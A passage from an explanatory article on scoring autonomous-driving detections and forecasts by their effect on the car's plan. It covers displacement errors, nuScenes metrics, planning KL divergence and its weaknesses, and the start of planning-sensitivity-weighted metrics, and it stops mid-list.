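# Planning-aware prediction and evaluation of other road users in autonomous driving

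## How a driving system uses forecasts of other road users, and how they are usually scored

Planning-aware prediction and evaluation methods train or score a self-driving car's detections and forecasts of other road users by their effect on the car's own plan. To keep its path clear of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, the car has to know where they are and roughly where they will be a few seconds later. Researchers have mostly scored this knowledge by the distance between the reported or forecast positions and the recorded ones. This distance is easy to compute and to compare between teams, but it doesn't measure how an error affects the car's plan. A two-metre error may make no difference to the car's path, or it may hide the fact that a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. Since about 2020, some researchers have tried to include the plan in the score.

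### From sensors to brakes

In an invented example, the self-driving car, which researchers call the ego vehicle, drives at 10 m/s. Pedestrian A stands on the kerb 25 m ahead and is about to step into the lane. Car C follows the ego vehicle.

In a modular system, the detector handles A first. It turns camera images and lidar points (laser distance measurements) into a list of objects. According to Autoware's *Perception*, a documentation page for an open-source driving system, each object in the list has a probability for each class (pedestrian, car, bicycle and so on), a position, a velocity and a shape. A tracker links the objects from one instant to the next. The predictor then adds several possible future paths to each object, each with its own confidence. For A, one path might run along the pavement and another across the lane.

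The planner receives these objects together with the map, the traffic lights and the ego vehicle's position and speed. In Autoware's *Planning*, the planner outputs a trajectory, a sequence of positions with a speed and an acceleration at each. The last step, in Autoware's *Control*, converts the trajectory into a target steering angle, speed and acceleration. The planner also receives unclassified obstacle points, so a pedestrian the detector misses may still appear in its input. Those points carry no velocity or forecast, so if A is still on the kerb, only the predictor can indicate that A will soon be in the road.

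Some systems separate these stages less cleanly. Autoware offers a learned planner as an alternative to its rule-based default, and that planner also receives the tracked objects from before the prediction step. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end, with learned numerical representations passing between its parts. The model still outputs explicit objects, forecasts of other road users' behaviour and candidate trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories before the car follows them. So the quality of detections and forecasts still matters in a deployed system that is no longer modular in the traditional sense.

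For the invented scene a toy planner will do. It finds the nearest road user ahead whom the predictor places in its lane, at distance $d$, and brakes just hard enough to stop there. A car that slows at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, so the required braking is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{10^2}{2\cdot 25} = 2\ \text{m/s}^2 .$$

If the predictor places nobody in the lane, the toy planner does not brake at all. Suppose the forecast for A is off by 2 m, so that A stays on the kerb. Braking falls from 2 m/s² to 0. A forecast for C that is off by 2 m changes nothing, because the toy planner takes no account of traffic behind it. (A better planner would, since hard braking with a car close behind has its own risk.)

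Real planners replan many times a second, so the error in A's forecast is harmful because it delays braking. If the forecast becomes correct one second later, the ego vehicle is 15 m from A and must brake at 3.3 m/s². After two seconds it is 5 m away and must brake at 10 m/s², about the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road.

### Scores for forecasts

Take $N$ road users and a forecast of $T$ time steps. Let $y_{t,n}$ be the recorded position of road user $n$ at step $t$, and $\hat y_{t,n}$ the forecast position. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between them over all steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

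$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_{t,n}-y_{t,n}\rVert ,\qquad \text{FDE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert \hat y_{T,n}-y_{T,n}\rVert .$$

A pedestrian at the kerb may cross or wait, and a predictor with a single guess has to bet on one of them. Most benchmarks therefore allow $K$ guesses and count only the best:

$$\text{minADE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_{k\le K}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y^{(k)}_{t,n}-y_{t,n}\rVert ,$$

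with minFDE as the same thing at the last step only. This is generous. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, the paper behind the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, found that minADE improves artificially as the number of guesses grows, because the confidence of each guess plays no part. A predictor that offers A's crossing as its sixth guess, at 1% confidence, scores as well as one that puts it first. A planner would probably treat the two quite differently.

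The formula also picks the best guess separately for each road user. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, point out that these guesses can come from different samples and together describe a future that the predictor never produced. Moving the minimum outside the sum over road users gives a joint score, which uses the same sample for every road user. On pedestrian datasets with $K=20$, the joint errors were often about twice those from choosing separately.

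The miss rate drops the size of the error and counts failures. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, a large collection of recorded driving, define a miss as a case where no guess ends within 2 m of the truth:

$$\text{MR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\min_{k\le K}\lVert \hat y^{(k)}_{T,n}-y_{T,n}\rVert>2\ \text{m}\right].$$

Ettinger and colleagues instead set separate thresholds along and across the direction of travel, and increase them with speed and with how far ahead the forecast is.

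Finally, a predictor that outputs a probability distribution $q(y\mid x)$ over futures $y$, given past observations $x$, can be scored by its negative log likelihood (NLL), $-\log q(y\mid x)$. The score is low if the predictor gave high probability to what happened. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, use it to show the trouble with all these scores. They imagine one pedestrian ahead of the car and one behind, moving independently. The NLL splits into a sum,

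$$-\log q(y^{\text{ahead}}\mid x)-\log q(y^{\text{behind}}\mid x),$$

and the two terms have equal weight. The ego vehicle's plan appears nowhere in it, nor in any of the formulas above.

The toy scene shows the same result numerically. The table averages over A and C, with one guess for each. The NLL values assume a bell curve of probability around the forecast end point, with a standard deviation of 1 m.

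| Forecast | FDE | Miss rate | Added NLL | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0 m | 0 | 0 | 2 m/s² |
| A off by 2 m, still on the kerb | 1 m | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C off by 2 m | 1 m | 0 | 2 | 2 m/s² |
| A in the lane, but 2 m too far up the road | 1 m | 0 | 2 | 1.85 m/s² |

Miss rate is the worst measure here. An error of exactly 2 m still counts as a hit, so the predictor gets a miss rate of zero even though the car keeps driving towards A.

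The effect of a prediction error depends on more than which road user it concerns. In the last row, two errors of the same size on the same person differ by a factor of more than ten in their effect on the brakes, depending on whether they cross the edge of the lane. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) describes a similar case, in which a human driver is about to turn right beside an autonomous vehicle. Two forecasts are equally far from the path the driver takes, but one triggers an evasive manoeuvre and the other leaves the plan unchanged.

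### Scores for detections

Detection scores are instead based on counts of matched objects. Precision is the share of reported objects that match a real one, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A detector attaches a confidence to each report, and accepting less confident reports raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall.

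The standard version comes from Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, which introduced a dataset of 1,000 annotated street scenes from Boston and Singapore. They count a match when the centres of the reported and the real object lie within a distance $d$ on the ground. Earlier benchmarks had required the two boxes to overlap, which is harsh on pedestrians and bicycles: their boxes are so small that a slight shift leaves no overlap at all. Write $\text{AP}_{c,d}$ for the average precision on object class $c$ at matching distance $d$. Averaging it over four distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m) and then over the ten classes gives the mean average precision,

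$$\text{mAP}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{c=1}^{10}\frac{\text{AP}_{c,\,0.5}+\text{AP}_{c,\,1}+\text{AP}_{c,\,2}+\text{AP}_{c,\,4}}{4}.$$

For the objects that do match, five further errors measure how well the detector got the position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing, for instance). The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines everything, with half the weight on mAP:

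$$\text{NDS}=\frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP}+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where $e_i$ is the $i$-th of those errors, averaged over classes. The formula has lasted. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still uses mAP and NDS in the same form.

Missing pedestrian A lowers the recall for pedestrians by exactly as much as missing someone on the pavement 35 m behind the car. Every class has the same weight, so one miss in a rare class lowers the score more than one miss in a common class. This difference reflects how often each class appears in the data and has little to do with danger.

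These benchmarks consider relevance to the ego vehicle only when choosing which road users to score. The nuScenes evaluation stops at a fixed range, which the code of d3d, a software library for such datasets, gives as 50 m for cars, 40 m for pedestrians and bicycles, and 30 m for traffic cones. Wilson and colleagues rate every road user for interest, partly by its relation to the ego vehicle, and make the highest-rated one the focus of the scenario. They also score the others within 30 m of the ego vehicle if they are tracked throughout the recording. Ettinger and colleagues score up to eight road users per scene and favour those that do not simply drive straight at constant speed.

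These rules would not reliably separate A from C. With C less than 30 m behind the ego vehicle, the Argoverse 2 rule can include both and count them equally. The Waymo rule would tend to exclude C, but because it drives steadily rather than because it is behind the ego vehicle. For the same reason, the rule would tend to exclude a lorry crossing the ego vehicle's path at constant speed.

### Judging a model by the decisions it supports

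A perfect forecast has zero displacement error and gives the planner the right input. Because predictors are imperfect, forecasts with lower displacement error are not always more useful to the planner. McAllister and colleagues argue that data and model capacity are limited, and that training for likelihood may use them on road users who are easy to predict. Most pedestrians walk along the pavement, so the few who cross add little to the average.

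An older idea from decision theory supplies the alternative. A forecast is good insofar as it leads to good decisions. If $c(u,y)$ is the cost of action $u$ when the future turns out to be $y$, a planner that relies on the forecast $q$ chooses

$$u^*(q)=\arg\min_u \int c(u,y)\,q(y\mid x)\,dy ,$$

and the cost of that action in the future that actually arrives is the measure of $q$.

Suppose braking carries a penalty of 1, and failing to brake when A steps out carries a penalty of 20. Braking then has the lower expected penalty whenever the probability that A steps out exceeds 5%. If A steps out, a predictor that had raised its estimate from 4% to 6% improves its NLL by only 0.4, yet the car now brakes. Raising the estimate from 6% to 60% improves the NLL by another 2.3 but doesn't change the car's decision. Someone who chose predictors by likelihood would value the second improvement far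 more than the first.

The best-known evidence that this happens in practice comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions and then uses the model to choose actions that earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, observed that these two stages optimise different things, a gap they named *objective mismatch*. Training maximises the likelihood of the next state $s'$ given the current state and action, $\sum_i\log p_\theta(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)$, while control maximises expected reward.

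One study compared likelihood with the reward earned for 1,000 learned models of cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and 2,400 of half-cheetah (a simulated running robot). Higher likelihood went with higher reward to some extent on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend on data from across the whole range of possible states.

A second experiment started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to expert level, and altered its last layer, about 1% of the parameters, to lower the reward without hurting the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The controls planned with the two models looked much the same except at one moment. Because this was a deliberate attack, it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model, but it does prove that a good likelihood doesn't guarantee a high reward.

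As a first remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to states near the best known trajectory. This improved the cartpole controller when datasets were small. But performance declined when the training data were too close to that trajectory, because the model became unreliable as soon as the controller strayed from it. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, which makes it impractical in most settings.

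Later papers also treat objective mismatch as a problem. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and policy on one shared objective. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives a taxonomy of the many proposed remedies. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) still describes the problem as unsolved, and as most serious when the environment changes after training.

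It is less certain how far the finding applies to driving. McAllister and colleagues cite it as a precedent but list several differences. A driving predictor models other people's movements, whereas the learned models in reinforcement learning describe the agent's own. Nobody has a satisfactory reward function for good driving, and real planners often contain hand-written logic that gradients cannot pass through. Planning KL divergence (PKL) and control-aware training avoid the need for a reward function by working from a planner's output. PKL compares the plans that follow from true and from reported detections, while control-aware training weights a predictor's training examples by their effect on the car's controls.

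## Scoring detections by how much they change the plan

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) introduced PKL, which scores a detector by how far its errors shift the planner's output. The size of the shift determines how much each error counts, so nobody has to decide in advance how much a missed lorry matters compared with a misplaced pedestrian.

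PKL measures the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution $Q$ departs from another, $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it becomes large when $Q$ assigns very low probability to something that is likely under $P$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

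### Reducing everyone's future to the ego vehicle's

Philion and colleagues begin with the whole scene and ask how one faulty detector changes the future of everyone in it. Number the ego vehicle 1 and the road users 2 to $N$. Let $x_t^i$ be the position of participant $i$ at time $t$ and $o_t^i$ what that participant perceives, with a star for perfect perception. If everyone perceives perfectly, the next $T$ steps have the joint distribution

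$$P=p(x_1^1,\dots,x_T^N\mid o_1^{*1},\dots,o_T^{*N}).$$

$Q$ is defined like $P$, except that the ego vehicle receives the detector's output instead of perfect observations. Everyone else still perceives perfectly. The ideal score would be $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$, but computing it would require a model of how every participant responds to every other.

To get something computable, they assume that everyone acts throughout the $T$ steps on what they perceived at the start. Nobody then reacts to anything that happens later, so the participants move independently and the joint distribution becomes a product with one factor for each. They also treat a participant's position at each time step as independent of its position at the others. Write $p^*_{i,t}$ for the distribution of participant $i$'s position at step $t$ given perfect perception at the start, and $\hat p_{1,t}$ for the ego vehicle's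 distribution when it relies on the detector. Then

$$P=\prod_{i,t}p^*_{i,t},\qquad Q=\prod_{t}\hat p_{1,t}\;\prod_{i\ge 2,\,t}p^*_{i,t}.$$

In the ratio $P/Q$, the factors for all the road users appear both above and below the line and cancel. Only the ego vehicle's own future remains:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p^*_{1,t}\,\|\,\hat p_{1,t}\bigr).$$

The resulting metric ignores how other road users react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for something that isn't there, the car behind must brake too or hit it. The quantity that Philion and colleagues started from included this consequence, but their metric leaves it out. They consider the omission acceptable over a few seconds, when good perception mainly helps the car to anticipate. They also assume that time steps are independent, which matters less because their argument would work without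 it.

The score in its final form also uses detections from the recent past. Write $o^*_{\le t}$ for the true objects up to the present moment $t$, $\hat o_{\le t}$ for the detector's version of them, and $x$ for the ego vehicle's position:

$$\text{PKL}=\sum_{0<\Delta\le T}D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*_{\le t})\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \hat o_{\le t})\bigr).$$

Here the planner $p_\theta$ is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. A perfect detector scores zero even if the planner is poor, because the planner then receives the same input both times.

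### The planner inside the score

The network uses an overhead grid that runs from 17 m behind the ego vehicle to 60 m ahead and 38.5 m to either side, with about 66,000 cells, each 0.3 m wide. The input is eight black-and-white images on this grid. Three come from the map and mark pedestrian crossings, walkways and car parks. The other five show the detected objects as boxes, at half-second intervals over the last two seconds. The output is 16 heat maps, one for each quarter of a second over the next four seconds. Each heat map gives the probability that the ego vehicle will be in each cell at that time.

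Philion and colleagues trained the network to imitate recorded driving, by maximising the probability it gave to the place where each vehicle really went:

$$\theta=\arg\min_{\theta'}\sum_{x_t}-\log p_{\theta'}(x_t\mid o^*_{\le t}).$$

They trained the planner on every annotated car in the nuScenes training set, not just the car that carried the sensors, treating each one as if it were the ego vehicle. This gave them about 1.2 million trajectories and a more accurate planner.

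The network is a planner only in a loose sense. It forecasts where a human driver would probably be, but it isn't given a destination or the state of the traffic lights, and it has no penalty for collisions. It also doesn't receive object classes, because all objects are drawn in the same image at each instant. It can therefore distinguish a pedestrian from a post of the same width only by where they are and how they move.

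### A worked example with two outcomes

Take the invented scene again, with pedestrian A about to step into the lane and car C behind. Replace the 16 heat maps with a single choice and write the planner's probabilities in the order (go on, stop). With true detections they are (0.1, 0.9). If the detector misses A, they become (0.9, 0.1), and

$$\text{PKL}=0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=-0.22+1.98=1.76\ \text{nats}.$$

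If the detector misses C instead, the plan barely changes. Average precision counts each of these errors as one missed object, but PKL differs between them by a factor of almost 900.

| Error | Plan from true detections | Plan from reported detections | PKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A missed | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.76 |
| Car C missed | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.12, 0.88) | 0.002 |
| Phantom pedestrian on a clear road | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.76 |

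The last row shows a weakness of PKL. When a detector reports a nonexistent pedestrian on a clear road, the plan changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), and the PKL is again 1.76. Stopping unnecessarily therefore gets the same score as driving at a real pedestrian, because PKL measures how much the plan changes, and a large change isn't always dangerous.

### Which errors raise the score

Philion and colleagues tested PKL on nuScenes, first by corrupting the ground-truth boxes. They shifted, rotated and resized boxes by random amounts, deleted some, and added phantom cars around the ego vehicle. Both PKL and NDS got worse with every kind of noise. The NDS formula explicitly penalizes such errors, but PKL has no such terms, so its response comes from what the planner learned about driving. Orientation errors affected PKL more strongly than NDS, which makes sense if a plan depends on where others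 are heading.

The team deleted five vehicles from each scene, choosing them by distance from the ego vehicle in one series and by speed in another. NDS stayed roughly constant because the number of misses did, but PKL rose when the missing vehicles were close or fast.

They also deleted objects one at a time to see which mattered most, and these were not always the nearest. They placed a phantom box, 1 m square, at different points in the scene in turn, and it did the most harm on the path the ego vehicle was most likely to take.

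Phantoms caused many of the worst scores when the team tested a real detector, MEGVII, which was a leading one at the time. Its highest PKL came from a phantom directly in front of the ego vehicle, which made the lorry ahead appear to roll backwards. The planner predicted that the ego vehicle would stop, when it should have carried on. Most of the other very bad cases also included phantoms close to the ego vehicle.

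MEGVII's best result came while the ego vehicle waited at a light. The detector reported several people who weren't there, but these false detections didn't affect the plan for a stationary car. Philion and colleagues concede that an autonomous taxi needs to detect people on the pavement, and they do not recommend using PKL as the only score.

### Asking people which errors are dangerous

To compare the scores with human judgement, the same team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker watched two short animations of the same scene with different detection errors and picked the more dangerous one. The team used only pairs on which PKL and NDS disagreed. Most of the errors were slight, typically 10 cm in position and size, 4° in heading, and a 5% chance of missing any given object, but every frame also contained one phantom object. Across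 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers' choices matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time.

That is well above the 50% that guessing would produce, but it covers only pairs on which the scores disagreed, so it doesn't measure how often PKL matches human judgement in general. Each scene had about ten responses, and people looking at the same two animations will tend to agree, so the evidence is closer to 75 independent observations than to 730. NDS is defined for a whole dataset, so the team had to devise a local version for short clips that left out any class absent from the clip.

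The judges were members of the public, and some misread the task. Some comments were relevant, such as one about a missed car that was "off to the side". Others described a crash, including one worker's comment that Herbie, the name the team gave the ego vehicle to encourage empathy, "runs into an object". Philion and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone understood from the survey what missed and phantom objects were.

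Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, later ran a similar comparison with 10 drivers and 258 pairs of scenarios. The drivers favored Li and Yang's own score, which measures how much an error harms planning, over PKL by 61% to 39%.

### Re-scoring the nuScenes entries

Later in 2020, *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues) computed PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The group included two of PKL's inventors and two of the people behind nuScenes, so this was not an outside evaluation.

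PKL takes a plain list of objects and ignores the detector's confidence in each one, so a detector that reports every low-confidence object would be scored as if it were sure of them all. For each class, they therefore kept only the detections above the confidence threshold that gave the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Keeping every car detection instead raised the median PKL of an entry called Noah from 0.65 to 2.02, a much larger difference than the 0.12 gap between Noah and MEGVII.

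Over all entries, the rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93. Among the stronger entries, with an mAP above 0.45, it fell to 0.47. So the two metrics mostly separate strong detectors from weak ones in the same way, but they often rank the strong ones differently. Some of the drop in correlation would be expected with any metric, because small differences can reorder entries with similar scores.

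Guo and colleagues also split the results by driving conditions. These are the figures for Noah, with the median PKL of each group:

| Condition | PKL (lower is better) | mAP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Ego vehicle stationary | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Moving at up to 2 m/s | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Moving at 10 to 12 m/s | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Up to 10 objects in the scene | 0.12 | 0.48 |
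| 120 to 130 objects | 3.11 | 0.66 |
| Rain | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Night | 0.25 | 0.39 |

At night, the detector became much worse at finding objects, yet its PKL improved to less than half the overall value. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. The low PKL therefore shows only that the detector's errors on those particular nights changed the plan very little, not that the detector works well in the dark.

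Speed has a similar effect. PKL was highest when the ego vehicle was crawling and fairly low at 10 to 12 m/s, although a late reaction is more dangerous at the higher speed. This is probably because a car moving steadily along a road will likely still be doing so in four seconds, whereas a crawling car might wait or pull away. An average PKL therefore gives most weight to moments when the car could plausibly do several things, which are not necessarily the dangerous moments. PKL also rose at intersections, by 0.06 for Noah and 0.18 for the camera-only entry MonoDIS. Some of the planner's uncertainty there is unrelated to detection, because its inputs don't show whether the car is going to turn. Guo and colleagues proposed adding the route and more past data to those inputs.

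Their last test placed a ring of phantom cars around the ego vehicle. Ten cars at a distance of 3 m gave a PKL of 216.7, about four times the mean of 54.63 for a detector that reports nothing. Thirty gave only 179.1, so a detector can improve its PKL by adding more false alarms. They guess that the planner looks for a way through moderate congestion but stays still in extreme congestion.

### Later uses

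A second paper by Philion, Kar and Fidler, *Implementing Planning KL-Divergence* (2020), described a Python package for the score and reported that nuScenes was adding it to the detection leaderboard. A survey, *Delving into the Devils of Bird's-eye-view Perception* (2022), included the score among the standard evaluation measures. More recent work has used PKL for purposes other than ranking detectors.

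Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, used object criticality to decide which detections to pass to the planner. On ten nuScenes sequences, they compared two detectors, REG and FCOS3D. REG had better average precision (0.45 against 0.32) but worse median PKL (22.7 against about 1). Its mean PKL of 79 was higher than the 54.63 for reporting no objects, though the 54.63 comes from the full validation set. Ceccarelli and Montecchi attribute the contrast between average precision and PKL to the size, orientation and velocity of the reported boxes, which average precision leaves out.

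They then rated how critical each detection was by its distance, its course and the time to a possible collision. Discarding the least critical detections cut REG's median PKL to 9.0. They also tried keeping every highly critical detection, however low its confidence. In one scene this recovered a bus directly relevant to the car's path, which REG had detected but the confidence threshold had removed. But overall the rule let in many phantoms, and the best median PKL they reached with it was 27.3, worse than before. Someone who tuned the system by PKL alone would therefore reject the rule that recovered the bus. They warn that PKL does not indicate whether a trajectory is safe.

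Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026), in *What's Hidden Matters*, applied PKL to road users that the car's sensors cannot see properly. They retrained the planner on nuScenes and gave it only the visible road users. Then they revealed the hidden ones one at a time. If $V$ is the visible set and $h$ a hidden road user, the importance of $h$ is

$$\text{Gain}(h)=\text{PKL}(V)-\text{PKL}(V\cup\{h\}).$$

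The team picked the scenes where hidden road users changed the plan most. For each scene, they had GPT-5 describe what the critical hidden road user was, what hid it and which visible clues suggested it was there. They then fine-tuned vision-language models (models that take images and text) on these descriptions. One 7-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 0.543, compared with 0.405 after training on randomly chosen hidden road users.

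The improvement is substantial, but some of it may reflect training data that resembled the test scenes, which came from the same PKL ranking. Accuracy here also means agreement with GPT-5's descriptions. Chahe and colleagues leave to future work whether this makes a car drive more safely.

### Whether a bad score is the planner's fault

*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) raised the main objection to PKL, which is that a worse score does not show whether the detector or the planner is responsible. A better planner might cope with the same detections, and some detectors might work well only with certain planners. The paper added that most real systems relied on methods such as trajectory optimisation and graph search, and that neural planners were much less common. Its own proposal starts from a planning cost that does not depend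 on any one planner.

The planner's grid had about 66,000 cells, each 30 cm wide. Its most likely cell was the right one 19.39% of the time, which is far better than chance, and the right cell was among its top five 37.41% of the time. The most likely position was on average 1.27 m from the true one. Philion and colleagues claimed only that the planner was "good enough" to reflect what matters in driving.

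*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) found that the released planner matched the recorded path less well than a simple baseline in which the ego vehicle keeps its current velocity, even though the planner had trained on 62 of the benchmark's 85 scenes.

PKL compares the planner's outputs with each other, so a planner could still be wrong about where the car will go and right about which detections matter. A diagnostic analysis in the appendix to Cong and Luong's paper is directly relevant to this possibility. They study when a car should run its detector at a higher image resolution, which takes more computing time and sometimes makes the resulting decision worse. They ranked frames by how much the higher resolution improved PKL, used it on the top fifth, and measured how much of the best possible benefit this choice captured, for several definitions of benefit.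 In the main version of the test, they gave correctly detected objects their true positions.

| What counts as a benefit | Share captured using PKL | Share captured at random |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the same planner's path from true detections | 0.869 | 0.123 |
| Closer to the path the human driver took | 0.359 | 0.061 |
| Lower loss for a simple braking controller | 0.242 | 0.122 |

The 0.869 is high largely because PKL and the target come from the same network. When the target was the human driver's path, PKL still captured far more than chance, so it carries information beyond its own planner. For the braking controller, PKL's 95% interval ran from 0.01 to 0.43, which included the random result, while a risk-weighted detection score captured 0.575. When the system had to estimate all positions from the camera image, the risk-weighted score fell to 0.227 and PKL reached 0.289. The objection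 is therefore largely right about scores from the released planner, which are a weak guide to which detection errors will matter for a different planner.

A developer can replace the planner, however. Li and Yang computed PKL with a conventional planner that their company had tested on roads in large cities. This version of PKL ranked three detectors in the same order as NDS. Over one detector's 15 rounds of training, NDS tended to keep rising, but PKL did not improve significantly after the seventh. They advise verifying the planner first and comparing PKL scores only if they come from the same planner.

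In the two-outcome example, suppose a more confident planner outputs (0.99, 0.01) instead of (0.9, 0.1) when the detector misses the pedestrian. PKL rises from 1.76 to 3.8, even though the planner's preferred action and the detector's error are the same.

Even with the car's own planner, whose quirks the developer wants to measure, a planner-based score can track driving performance less closely than NDS, which ignores the planner. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) trained 16 detectors and fed the output of each to a planner called PlanT, which drove in the CARLA simulator. Their planner-based score, which is closely related to PKL, was the average distance between PlanT's path from true detections and its path from reported ones. It had a correlation of 0.78 with the overall driving score and 0.77 with the number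 of collisions, compared with 0.85 and 0.91 for NDS.

The same planner did the scoring and the driving, so a mismatch between planners can't explain the result. There were only sixteen detectors, in pairs that shared a design, so the smaller of the two gaps may be chance. The gap for collisions is harder to dismiss as chance. One possible explanation is the weakness shown in the two-outcome example. A distance between plans counts unnecessary braking as heavily as a failure to brake, but usually only the failure to brake leads to a collision.

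## Scoring forecasts by how sensitive the planning cost is to each road user

PKL computes its score with one particular planner, so a flaw in that planner may cause a bad result. Ivanovic and Pavone proposed a score that needs no planner. They take a cost that a planner would try to keep low, and measure how steeply it changes as a road user's detected or forecast position moves. This steepness, called the planning sensitivity to that road user, determines how much an error in the position affects the score. They presented the idea in 2021 as a proof of concept for forecasts, then extended it to detections in a longer paper at a 2022 conference on intelligent vehicles.

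### Four requirements and a reason to avoid planners

Ivanovic and Pavone begin with what any task-aware metric should satisfy:

1. It captures asymmetries, so that a catastrophic error counts for more than a harmless one of the same size.
2. It takes account of the task but does not depend on one method of doing it.
3. It is cheap enough to compute over large datasets.
4. People can interpret it.

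The second requirement rules out the obvious approach of adapting PKL to forecasts. Developers use different planners, so a score tied to one planner is of limited use to developers who use another. A planner may also need forecasts in a certain format, which would favour the predictors that produce it.

A planning cost specifies what makes a drive good, but not which algorithm to use to plan it. It might penalise leaving the lane centre, steering or braking hard, and coming close to other road users. Graph search and trajectory optimisation can both minimise the same cost, though they may return different paths. Ivanovic and Pavone try to keep the choice of cost neutral by learning the cost from recordings of human drivers.

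### Learning the cost from recorded driving

Their cost is a weighted sum of features $f_i$, such as the squared distance from the lane centre:

$$c=\sum_i\theta_i f_i .$$

People choose the features, and inverse optimal control fits the weights $\theta_i$ to recorded drives. It searches for a cost under which those drives would have been good choices, whereas ordinary optimal control starts from a cost and searches for the best drive.

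The version they use comes from Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*. It supposes that a driver picks a sequence of controls $u$ with a probability that falls exponentially as the cost rises:

$$P(u)=\frac{e^{-c(u)}}{\int e^{-c(\tilde u)}\,d\tilde u}.$$

The best weights are those that make the recorded drives most probable. The difficulty is the integral, which runs over every drive the person could have made. Levine and Koltun avoid it by approximating the cost near the recorded drive with a quadratic function, for which the integral has a known solution. Let $\nabla c$ be the gradient of the cost with respect to the controls, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives and $n$ the number of control values. Then

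$$\log P(u)\approx-\tfrac12\,\nabla c^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla c+\tfrac12\log|H|-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi .$$

The first term reaches its maximum, zero, when the recorded drive is at a local minimum, where small changes to the controls don't lower the cost. The second term favours minima around which the cost rises steeply. Without this term, the method could set every weight to zero, which would give all drives the same cost.

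An invented example shows how a recorded drive pins down the weights. A driver passes a parked car whose centre is 2 m to the right of the lane centre, and moves $u$ metres to the left to give it room. Suppose the cost is

$$\theta_{\text{lane}}\,u^2+\theta_{\text{near}}\,\varphi(2+u),\qquad \varphi(d)=e^{-d^2/(2\cdot 2^2)},$$

where $\varphi$ is a Gaussian bump with a width (standard deviation) of 2 m, so that being close is expensive. If the driver moves over by half a metre, the cost is flat at that point only if $\theta_{\text{near}}$ is 3.5 times $\theta_{\text{lane}}$. If the driver moves over by a full metre, the ratio has to be 8.2.

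The method can learn from drivers who aren't right about everything, such as Levine and Koltun's example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route. But it uses only the shape of the cost close to the paths people drove. The moments that matter most for dangerous forecasts are those when another road user is about to occupy the spot the ego vehicle is heading for. Ordinary recordings contain few such moments, so their learned cost depends heavily on the shape assumed for $\varphi$.

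### From gradients to weights

With the cost in hand, the planning sensitivity to road user $a$ is the size of the gradient with respect to that road user's forecast positions, $g_a=\lVert\nabla_{\hat y_a}c\rVert$. A planning-informed metric multiplies each road user's ordinary error $E_a$, for instance its ADE, by a weight that depends on the sensitivities:

$$\text{PI-metric}=\frac1N\sum_{a=1}^{N}w_a\,E_a .$$

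Ivanovic and Pavone suggest two general rules for the weights:
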